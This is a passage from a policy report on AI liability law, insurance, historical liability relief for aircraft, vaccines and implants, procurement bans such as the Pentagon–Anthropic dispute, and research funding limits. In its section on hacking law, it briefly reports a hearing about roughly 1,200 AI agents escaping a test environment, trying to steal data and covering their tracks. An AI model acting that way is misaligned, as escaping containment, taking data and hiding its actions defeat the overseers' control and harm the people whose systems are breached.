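American lawmakers have drafted several bills but enacted none. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025 to class AI systems as products. Parents could then sue as they would over "a defective toy car", a phrase quoted by Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill deals with one form of leakage by requiring foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. Developers that refuse could not deploy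 their systems in the country, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further on design by not requiring victims to prove that a safer alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

In the autumn of 2026, attention turned to AI agents that break into computer systems. Witnesses at a Senate hearing discussed an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human told the agent to hack anything. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be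 a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds gaps in the law, which are most serious for model developers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that ordinary tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

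Two proposals followed within days:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law to add criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. This is essentially a negligence test, but one that could send executives to prison.
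- The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so this is strict liability.

Trahan's CLAIM Act would do more to slow AI than the senators' bill, because each additional agent would add to a developer's expected costs. Under the senators' bill, a developer could protect itself by meeting a standard of care, with no limit on how fast it went. Either law could also affect development before release, because agents have caused harm during internal testing. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing legislation that includes company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats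 Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Insurers as private regulators

When a company buys insurance against being sued, the insurer puts its own money at risk. The insurer can influence the company by charging more for riskier behaviour, making cover conditional on precautions such as an outside audit, or excluding some risks altogether. American fire insurers used this power over electrical goods from the 1890s, when they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

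Insurance makes a company pay now for lawsuits it may lose years later, and the company can compare the premium with the cost of a safeguard. However, an insured company may also become less careful, since the insurer will pay for the harm. To prevent this, the insurer has to be able to measure the risk, and there is little past data on harm done by AI.

Many insurers have chosen to exclude AI liabilities instead. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

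Insurers particularly worry about losses that occur at the same time. They can cover thousands of drivers because the drivers do not all crash on the same day. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

A few insurers see AI as an opportunity. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. The amounts insured are modest compared with the largest risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.3% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real amount of cover was much lower.

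Insurance exclusions for AI probably slow its use more than its development. A hospital that loses cover for AI-related harm may postpone buying an AI system, which costs the developer some revenue. But the developer can keep building AI without insurance, because no general rule requires developers to have it.

### Causation, delay and catastrophe

Someone who sues an AI company has to show that the model caused the harm. In the suicide cases, the company can argue that illness or trouble at home was the cause. When an agent does damage, the developer and the business that deployed it can blame each other. The European presumptions are one remedy. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its customers. It would also rule out the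 defence that the model acted on its own, as a California law already does.

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. Garcia's son died in February 2024, the main ruling came 15 months later, and the companies agreed to settle nearly two years after his death. Developers release new models every few months, so a verdict may concern a system that nobody sells any more. Legislators can't do much about this, because courts need time to establish the facts.

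Liability can also discourage a company from looking for danger. If its staff test for a hazard and find it, their report becomes evidence that the company knew about it. A legislature can respond by offering immunity to companies that accept audits and publish what they find, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls a "carrot". This gives up some deterrence in exchange for better information, and it only makes sense if the audits are demanding.

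Liability is hardest to apply to a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for near misses. When a model does limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add an amount for the larger risk the developer took.

In the earlier example, the developer faced an expected payment of $0.2 billion for $1 billion of expected harm, a shortfall of $0.8 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a small incident that leads to a suit. An award of $4 billion after such an incident would raise the expected payment by the missing $0.8 billion, since 20% of $4 billion is $0.8 billion. A firm worth $20 billion could pay the award, and it would do so before any catastrophe.

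Such punitive damages would be hard to set because a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts on each side might disagree by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the small incident did $10 million of damage, a $4 billion award would be 400 times the compensation.

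Compulsory insurance is the other main fix. If developers had to hold, say, $10 billion of cover before releasing a frontier model, a company that no insurer would cover could not release one. The insurer would in effect be issuing a licence, with its own money at stake if it judged badly. But it would have no financial reason to worry about harm above the policy limit, so the problem of limited assets would remain for harm beyond that amount.

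American nuclear law reduces this problem by making the whole industry share the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a pool, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to object to a rival's reckless release. However, Price-Anderson caps the industry's liability at roughly the size of the pool. The same cap on AI developers would leave most of a $100 billion loss with the victims or the taxpayer.

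## What liability did to light aircraft, vaccines and medical implants

Few suits against AI companies have reached a verdict, so evidence on whether liability slows an industry has to come from older products. In the 1980s and 1990s, American makers of light aircraft, childhood vaccines and medical implants all said that lawsuits were driving companies out of their markets. The evidence supports their claim better for vaccines and implants than for aircraft, but Congress limited the suits for all three.

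### Why light aircraft sales collapsed

General aviation covers civil aircraft that airlines do not fly, and most of these are small propeller planes. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 of them in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to Econlib. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston planes in 1986, and its rival Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

The manufacturers blamed product liability. Courts had moved towards strict liability in the 1960s and 1970s, and people could sue over a plane of any age. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, cites an industry study that put the cost of claims and legal defence at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Cessna went on spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits while it was making no piston planes, according to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*. One suit concerned a 47-year-old aircraft. *Strict Product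 Liability and Safety* (2008), by the economists Nelson and Drews, attributes a 90% fall in sales to the rise in liability costs and says the rise also made flying more dangerous, because owners kept older planes for longer.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. By 1985 shipments had already dropped to 2,029, and more than nine-tenths of the eventual fall had taken place. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) points out that liability insurance was still getting cheaper in the early 1980s and that premiums jumped only several years after sales began to drop. In 1982 insurers paid out more than 20 times as much in aircraft injury claims as they collected in premiums, so they, rather than the manufacturers, were bearing much of the early cost.

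The industry had many other problems. Fuel prices soared in 1979, a key interest rate reached 19% in 1981, and a recession followed. Tarry and Truitt (1995) argue in *Rhetoric and Reality* that manufacturers had also built far too many planes. Flight schools had ordered extra aircraft because veterans were rushing to train before a government subsidy ended, and dealers had bought planes hoping to resell them at inflated prices. A small plane can last 30 years, so buyers in the 1980s had many cheap used ones to choose from. Changes in tax law then raised the effective price of a new plane by about 10%. Makers of other expensive leisure goods also suffered. Spending on private boats fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982.

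Tarry and Truitt also found a flaw in the industry's best-known statistic, that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the cost of each new plane. The manufacturers had divided their whole liability bill by the number of planes they built that year. A company that has 100,000 planes in service, pays $20 million a year for insurance and builds 200 planes has a liability cost of $100,000 per new plane. If it built 2,000, the cost would be about $10,000 each. The statistic was high largely because sales had already collapsed. A manufacturer that stopped production, as Cessna did, was still liable for its old planes.

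Some of the suits were also justified. In the 1950s, after a series of fatal crashes, government investigators recommended that Beech redesign the Bonanza's V-shaped tail. An internal study found that a conventional tail would cost $1,047 more per plane. Beech denied any defect for more than 25 years and fixed the tail only after it lost a lawsuit.

Tarry and Truitt conclude that liability deepened the slump and perhaps prolonged it, but was not its main cause. Their account fits the dates better than Nelson and Drews's. Liability probably mattered most after 1985, when shipments still fell by more than half even though the economy was growing again.

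### What happened after Congress limited the suits

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars suits against a manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after it delivered the plane. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. People who were not on board can still sue, and so can victims if the manufacturer hid the danger from regulators.

Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and Cessna reopened its single-engine lines in 1996. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. The experts GAO consulted rated the act as the biggest reason for the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and a new system for sharing business jets. Cessna also had other incentives, including free land and $20 million in cash from state and local governments.

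The recovery was small compared with the collapse. Shipments in 2000 were 16% of their 1978 level. In 2025 manufacturers worldwide shipped 3,230 planes, according to the trade association GAMA (2026), less than a fifth of what American factories alone had shipped in 1978. If lawsuits had been the main cause of the collapse, the act should have raised shipments more. But it was only a partial test, because manufacturers remained liable for a new plane's first 18 years.

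The act also let economists study how liability affects the people who use a product. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok compared planes just before and after they turned 18. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety should come from the owner and pilot. They found that people who had lost the right to sue flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The design of those planes was already fixed, so this does not show that liability is useless for safety. A manufacturer that expected no suits might have designed them less carefully.

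### Vaccine makers leave the market

Liability had a quicker effect on the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 1982 a television documentary claimed that the whooping cough component caused brain damage. Parents filed a handful of suits a year around 1980 and more than 200 in 1985. Later research largely cleared the vaccine of causing permanent brain damage.

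Vaccines were a small and not very profitable business, so companies had little reason to keep selling them and fight the lawsuits. By the end of 1984 only one company, Lederle, was still supplying DTP to the American market, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses to save stock. A dose had cost well under a dollar at the start of the decade, but by 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

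The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates families without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. They can refuse its award and go to court, but the act blocks most claims they might bring there. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the act blocks every claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

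The case for blaming liability is much stronger for the vaccine than for aircraft. Demand had not collapsed, since most states required the vaccine for school, and most of the price increase was to cover lawsuits. But the suits reduced the supply of an existing vaccine, which is different from slowing research on new ones.

### A few cents' worth of plastic

The best evidence that liability can slow research comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had plenty of money and had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant.

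*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants made with its plastic. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from selling plastic for the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning all stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, including makers of heart valves and other products not involved in the suits. In a survey a few years later, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

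A simple model from the study explains why suppliers would leave rather than raise their prices. Set the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of plastic at 1, and let *l* be the supplier's expected legal cost per unit on the same scale. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and production costs nothing, the supplier's best price is

p = (1 + l) / 2

Without liability, the supplier's most profitable price is 0.5. If the expected legal cost is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and sales halve. Once the cost exceeds 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier abandons implants and keeps selling plastic to carmakers and textile companies.

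Galasso and Luo measured the effect on research by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because inventors might have given up on those for other reasons. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew.

Galasso and Luo found that patenting by American implant makers fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which faced the same patients and the same courts but could more easily buy plastic abroad. This counts against two other explanations for the fall, that patients had become frightened of all implants or that implant makers feared being sued themselves. Some companies may have moved their researchers to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap, but the study suggests that few did. The suppliers' own patenting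 of plastics did not fall.

A suit against a company that supplies all implant makers can restrain the whole field, stopping work even on products that nobody has complained about, while a suit against one implant maker mostly threatens that company and its close competitors. A later study of leading device companies, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, supports this contrast. It found that suits over one type of device reduced launches of new products of that type but not of other types, and did not reduce patenting.

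In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered four or five years later but never rose above its old trend to make up for the lost years, so the suits seem to have prevented some inventions rather than delaying them.

### Moderate and very high liability

Liability can also encourage research, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15%.

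The study compared different companies around the same time, so it can't fully separate cause from effect. Companies that launch many new products may attract more lawsuits, which would produce the same correlation at moderate levels of liability. But Galasso and Luo got a similar result with a better design in 2017. When American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell, apparently because doctors had less need for equipment that prevents injuries.

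Reducing very high liability seems to have the opposite effect. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 compensation fund. Together they were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines.

These findings mean that moderate liability may not slow AI development. It could push developers to spend more on safety research, some of which, such as work on making models more reliable, would also make their products more useful.

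### Limiting liability before an industry starts

Nuclear companies obtained a limit on their liability before they had built much. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Reactor manufacturers such as Westinghouse told Congress that they could not risk the whole company on a small part of their business, and DuPont later reasoned in much the same way about implants.

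The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to buy the available insurance, promised another $500 million of government money, and capped liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the estimated damage. The act also protected the companies that supplied the plants. Congress meant it to last ten years while insurers gained experience, but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. An industry-wide pool later replaced the government's money and now pays for large accidents.

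In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, a lower court had found that Duke Power probably could not have finished two of its nuclear plants without the act. If so, ordinary liability law would have severely restrained nuclear power, and Congress removed the restraint because it wanted the industry to exist.

### When legislatures come to the rescue

| Industry | Effect of liability on supply | Federal relief | Time to relief |
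|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Companies reluctant to build | 1957 cap and government cover | Before most plants |
| Vaccines | One DTP supplier left by 1984 | 1986 no-fault fund | About two years |
| Light aircraft | Cessna stopped piston production in 1986 | 1994 limit of 18 years | Eight years |
| Implants | Material suppliers left from about 1990 | 1998 protection for suppliers | About eight years |

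In all four cases, liability lost much of its force after it threatened the supply of something that voters or the government wanted. Congress acted even faster in the swine flu emergency of 1976. Insurers refused to cover a new vaccine, and within weeks Congress had made the federal government the defendant in any suits. A 2005 law lets the health secretary give similar protection in advance, and it protected the makers of COVID-19 vaccines.

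Congress does not always rescue manufacturers from lawsuits. The maker of Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 because of suits alleging birth defects, although most of the research found no such effect. The women who wanted the pill had no organised lobby, and Congress did nothing. No equivalent was available in the United States until 2013. Asbestos suits bankrupted dozens of companies, but asbestos was deadly and builders had substitutes, and a proposed national compensation fund failed in the Senate in 2006. By contrast, Kansas's members of Congress led the campaign for the 1994 act to protect aircraft manufacturers because so many planes were made in their state.

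### What AI companies have in common with these industries

Like DuPont, the big chip makers and cloud companies are among a few large suppliers serving a whole field, but they have much more to lose by leaving it. DuPont left a market that was worth almost nothing to it, whereas AI chips are the main business of Nvidia, the leading supplier, and a $40 million legal bill would be trivial beside its sales. The big cloud companies have invested heavily in AI developers and build their own models. They are more likely to demand that customers insure themselves, or to refuse a few risky ones, than to stop serving AI altogether. Suits on the scale of the implant cases would therefore have little effect on frontier training.

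The developers themselves are closer to DuPont's position. Thousands of small companies build products on a handful of models, and if one of those companies goes bankrupt after its product hurts someone, the developer is the obvious party to sue. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might cut off the riskiest customers, because harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are start-ups. A developer could decide that medical advice or companions for teenagers bring in too little money to justify the risk of lawsuits, and forbid its customers to offer them. That would restrain some uses of AI without slowing the development of new models.

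Developers also differ in how long their liability lasts. A company that runs a model on its own computers can end the risk of new injuries by retiring it, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies and could face suits over them for years, as Cessna did over its old aircraft.

If courts or legislators made liability heavy enough to stop frontier AI development, there is a good chance that the federal government would shield developers from it. There are few developers, insurers offer little cover for their largest risks, and the government wants the United States to lead in AI, much as it wanted a nuclear industry in 1957. But AI developers are less popular than vaccine makers were, and one company's withdrawal would not create a shortage, because customers can usually switch to a rival's model. The case for protection would be much stronger if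 several developers threatened to withdraw at once, or if hospitals and the armed forces depended on a model that its developer could no longer insure.

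## Procurement bans and research funding conditions

A government that does not want to outlaw a technology, or lacks the votes to do so, can tell its agencies not to buy it, forbid its contractors to use it, or withhold research grants. The technology stays legal, and anyone with other customers or funding can continue.

### How far a refusal to buy reaches

The effect of a procurement ban depends first on how much of a developer's revenue it can reach. A hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year, including $200 million from federal agencies and $4 billion from companies that hold federal contracts. Of that $4 billion, $600 million is for work those companies do for the government.

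- If agencies stop buying, the ban covers 2% of the developer's revenue.
- If contractors must also keep the model out of their government work, it covers 8%.
- If contractors may not use the model for anything, it covers 42%.

The US government spends about $750 billion a year on contracts, so banning contractors from any use of an AI model would force many companies to choose between using the model and doing business with the government.

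Even a 42% loss for one developer might not slow AI, though. Its former customers still want a model, so they pay a rival, which can spend the money on its own next training run. Unless the ban covers every product of the same kind, nearly all of the spending the developer loses could go to rivals. Similarly, a cut in research funding slows a field only if the government supplies much of its money and nobody else replaces it.

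### Bans on Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Within weeks Taiwan, Australia and several American states, beginning with Texas, barred it from government devices. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and had very probably copied abilities from American models by training on their outputs. The committee also suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

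In June the committee's chair and senior Democrat introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office before using such models. The defence act passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

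Banning DeepSeek from government devices addresses the risk from its app, which sends what users type to China. The ban does much less to keep the model itself out of government, because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An American company can download them, run the model on its own computers and build it into a product it sells to the government.

On 20 November 2026, two committee chairmen released a joint report on this problem (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had spent seven months investigating how American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. In the foreword, they warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley,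 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want to create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, without which a contractor could break the rule unknowingly.

The chairmen's first set of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and they are not trying to slow AI. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with the same aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

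The bans would mainly change whose models American contractors use. They would do little to the Chinese developers' finances in the short run, because many users download the models without paying, and the chairmen themselves report that state investors and subsidised computing are keeping the leading developers running despite heavy losses.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The harshest U.S. procurement measure against an AI developer targeted an American company, Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare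 and on mass surveillance of Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened to blacklist it or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since blacklisting implies that Claude is a danger to national security and invoking the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

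Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for a phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, the broadest kind of ban in the example above. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban.

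In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model.

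The federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

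Lin's ruling is still in effect, so the ban now has the narrower scope that MeriTalk described in the spring. Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, but contractors can use it in other work and other agencies can buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

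The dispute does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's research. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced a new model called Mythos, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. The government's lawyers pointed out that investors had also raised their valuation of the company. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented most of the damage, so nobody knows what a full boycott would have done. Anthropic told her that such a boycott could have cost billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

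The Pentagon was also using its buying power to loosen restrictions on AI. It was punishing a developer for limiting what customers could do with its model, and in January Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. Rival developers could see that they might lose their own contracts if they kept similar restrictions.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

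Congress had already imposed a boycott similar to Hegseth's on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee called their equipment a threat to American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

Congress acted six years later, in section 889 of the defence act for 2019. Agencies could not buy the equipment from August 2019, and from August 2020 they could not sign a contract with any company that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the system had nothing to do with government work. Officials expected contractors to spend about $12 billion on compliance in the first year. Hegseth had announced a similar rule in a social media post, without a statute like section 889 to support it.

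Removing the equipment already in use took much longer. A separate law in 2020 required carriers that received federal subsidies to remove it and promised to repay them. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to about $5 billion, so carriers received roughly 40 percent of their costs and many could not finish the removal. Congress provided the rest in December 2024, twelve years after the first warning.

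Carriers kept building mobile networks under the ban, because they could buy equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung instead. The ban also had little effect on Huawei, which had never sold much in the United States. Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019 and 4% in 2020, then fell by 29% in 2021, after American export controls had cut off its supply of advanced chips.

The two chairmen think Chinese AI models will be harder to remove than Huawei's equipment, since an inspector can at least find a radio on a tower. That seems right for a model hidden inside another company's product. A business that knows which model it uses may find it easier to switch, as Anthropic's partner did.

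### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police from using facial recognition, software that matches a face in a photograph or video against a database. More than a dozen other cities followed, including Boston. Most of these laws work like procurement bans. They bar the city from using the technology but leave private companies free to develop and sell it.

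The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around the bans by asking neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. Some governments have since loosened their rules. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the software without the legislature's approval, but the following year it allowed them to use it for a list of purposes. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council voted to let police use it to investigate serious offences.

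City bans on facial recognition probably reduced searches by the police forces they covered, but the technology kept improving. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and airports, phone makers and foreign governments also buy facial recognition. Clearview AI, which sells it to police, had about 3 billion photographs in its database in early 2020 and more than 30 billion three years later. Amazon stopped selling its software to police in 2020, but more in response to nationwide protests over police violence than to any city's ban.

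### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

Scientists take embryonic stem cells from human embryos a few days old, which destroys the embryo. The cells can turn into any type of tissue, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. Officials first spoke of more than 60 lines, but only about 21 became available. Scientists could legally create new lines with other money, but many had to set up separate laboratories to avoid using federally funded equipment.

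The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated the effect by tracking which countries' scientists built on the field's main discoveries. American output was 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the limit. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. After that, researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners led a recovery, presumably because they could most easily find other money.

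California then more than replaced the missing federal funds. In November 2004, 59% of its voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, to be spent at up to about $300 million a year. The federal National Institutes of Health spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research that year. Lawsuits by opponents delayed the main bond sales until 2007. President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit in 2009.

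The limit had an effect, but only for a few years. It also gave Californian politicians a chance to attract scientists from the rest of the country, and other states set up smaller funds of their own. A federal refusal to fund AI research would give states and companies the same opportunity.

### Federal money for dangerous virus experiments

In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how pandemics might begin. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

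The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them, leaving 11 halted. Its reach also depended on how officials interpreted the definition. In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group, continue making hybrid bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology because it had decided that the pause did not cover the work. Many critics still dispute that decision. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews, which covered only a handful of projects in the following years.

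President Trump went further in May 2025. His executive order cut off federal money for such research in China, Iran and other countries he judged to have inadequate oversight, and paused it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. The order also reaches beyond government-funded experiments. Institutions that want federal life-science grants must certify that they do not take part in such research abroad, and those that break the rules can lose eligibility for up to five years. Few universities could survive that, so it is a much stronger threat than the loss of a single grant.

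Funding limits restricted this research more than they had restricted stem cell research, because few private investors want to fund work that needs expensive secure laboratories and seldom leads to a product. No state offered to take over the funding, whereas California had done so for stem cells.

### When most of the money is private

Frontier AI, by contrast, depends very little on government research funding. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States, has an annual budget of about $9 billion for all fields. The four largest American cloud and internet companies spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Ending all government funding for AI research would hurt universities but barely affect frontier developers. It might also make AI less safe, because some of the lost research would be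 on testing models and understanding how they work.

The government has more power over products that only governments buy. Autonomous weapons have few lawful private customers, so if the US government decided not to buy them, American companies would lose most of their reason to develop them, unless they could export to allies.

The government can probably get developers of general-purpose models to make changes that cost little by requiring them in the models it buys. In 1993 President Bill Clinton told agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving electricity, and manufacturers soon applied the standard to the computers they sold to everyone. An agency could similarly require an outside safety test before buying a model, which would also benefit the developer's other customers, as with California's AI law.

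A procurement condition is much less likely to secure a long delay, because a developer can give up the contract. Anthropic was willing to lose an agreement worth up to $100 million a year rather than drop two restrictions. A developer asked to postpone a model worth billions would have a far stronger reason to refuse.

To slow frontier AI through procurement, Congress would have to copy section 889 and bar agencies from contracting with any company that uses a model developed in a forbidden way. The large cloud companies all have federal contracts, so such a rule could reach most of the industry and have nearly the same effect as an outright ban. It would also cut off agencies, including the armed forces, from the models they now depend on, unless at least one capable developer complied.

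## Licensing and approval before release

Refusing a developer a licence restrains it more than ending its government contract, because without a licence it cannot legally sell to anyone. Many governments license new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. By December 2026, no national legislature had required licences for frontier AI models, but the Trump administration had come close to doing so without a new law.

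### How a licence works

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, adapted mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would take each model through five stages:

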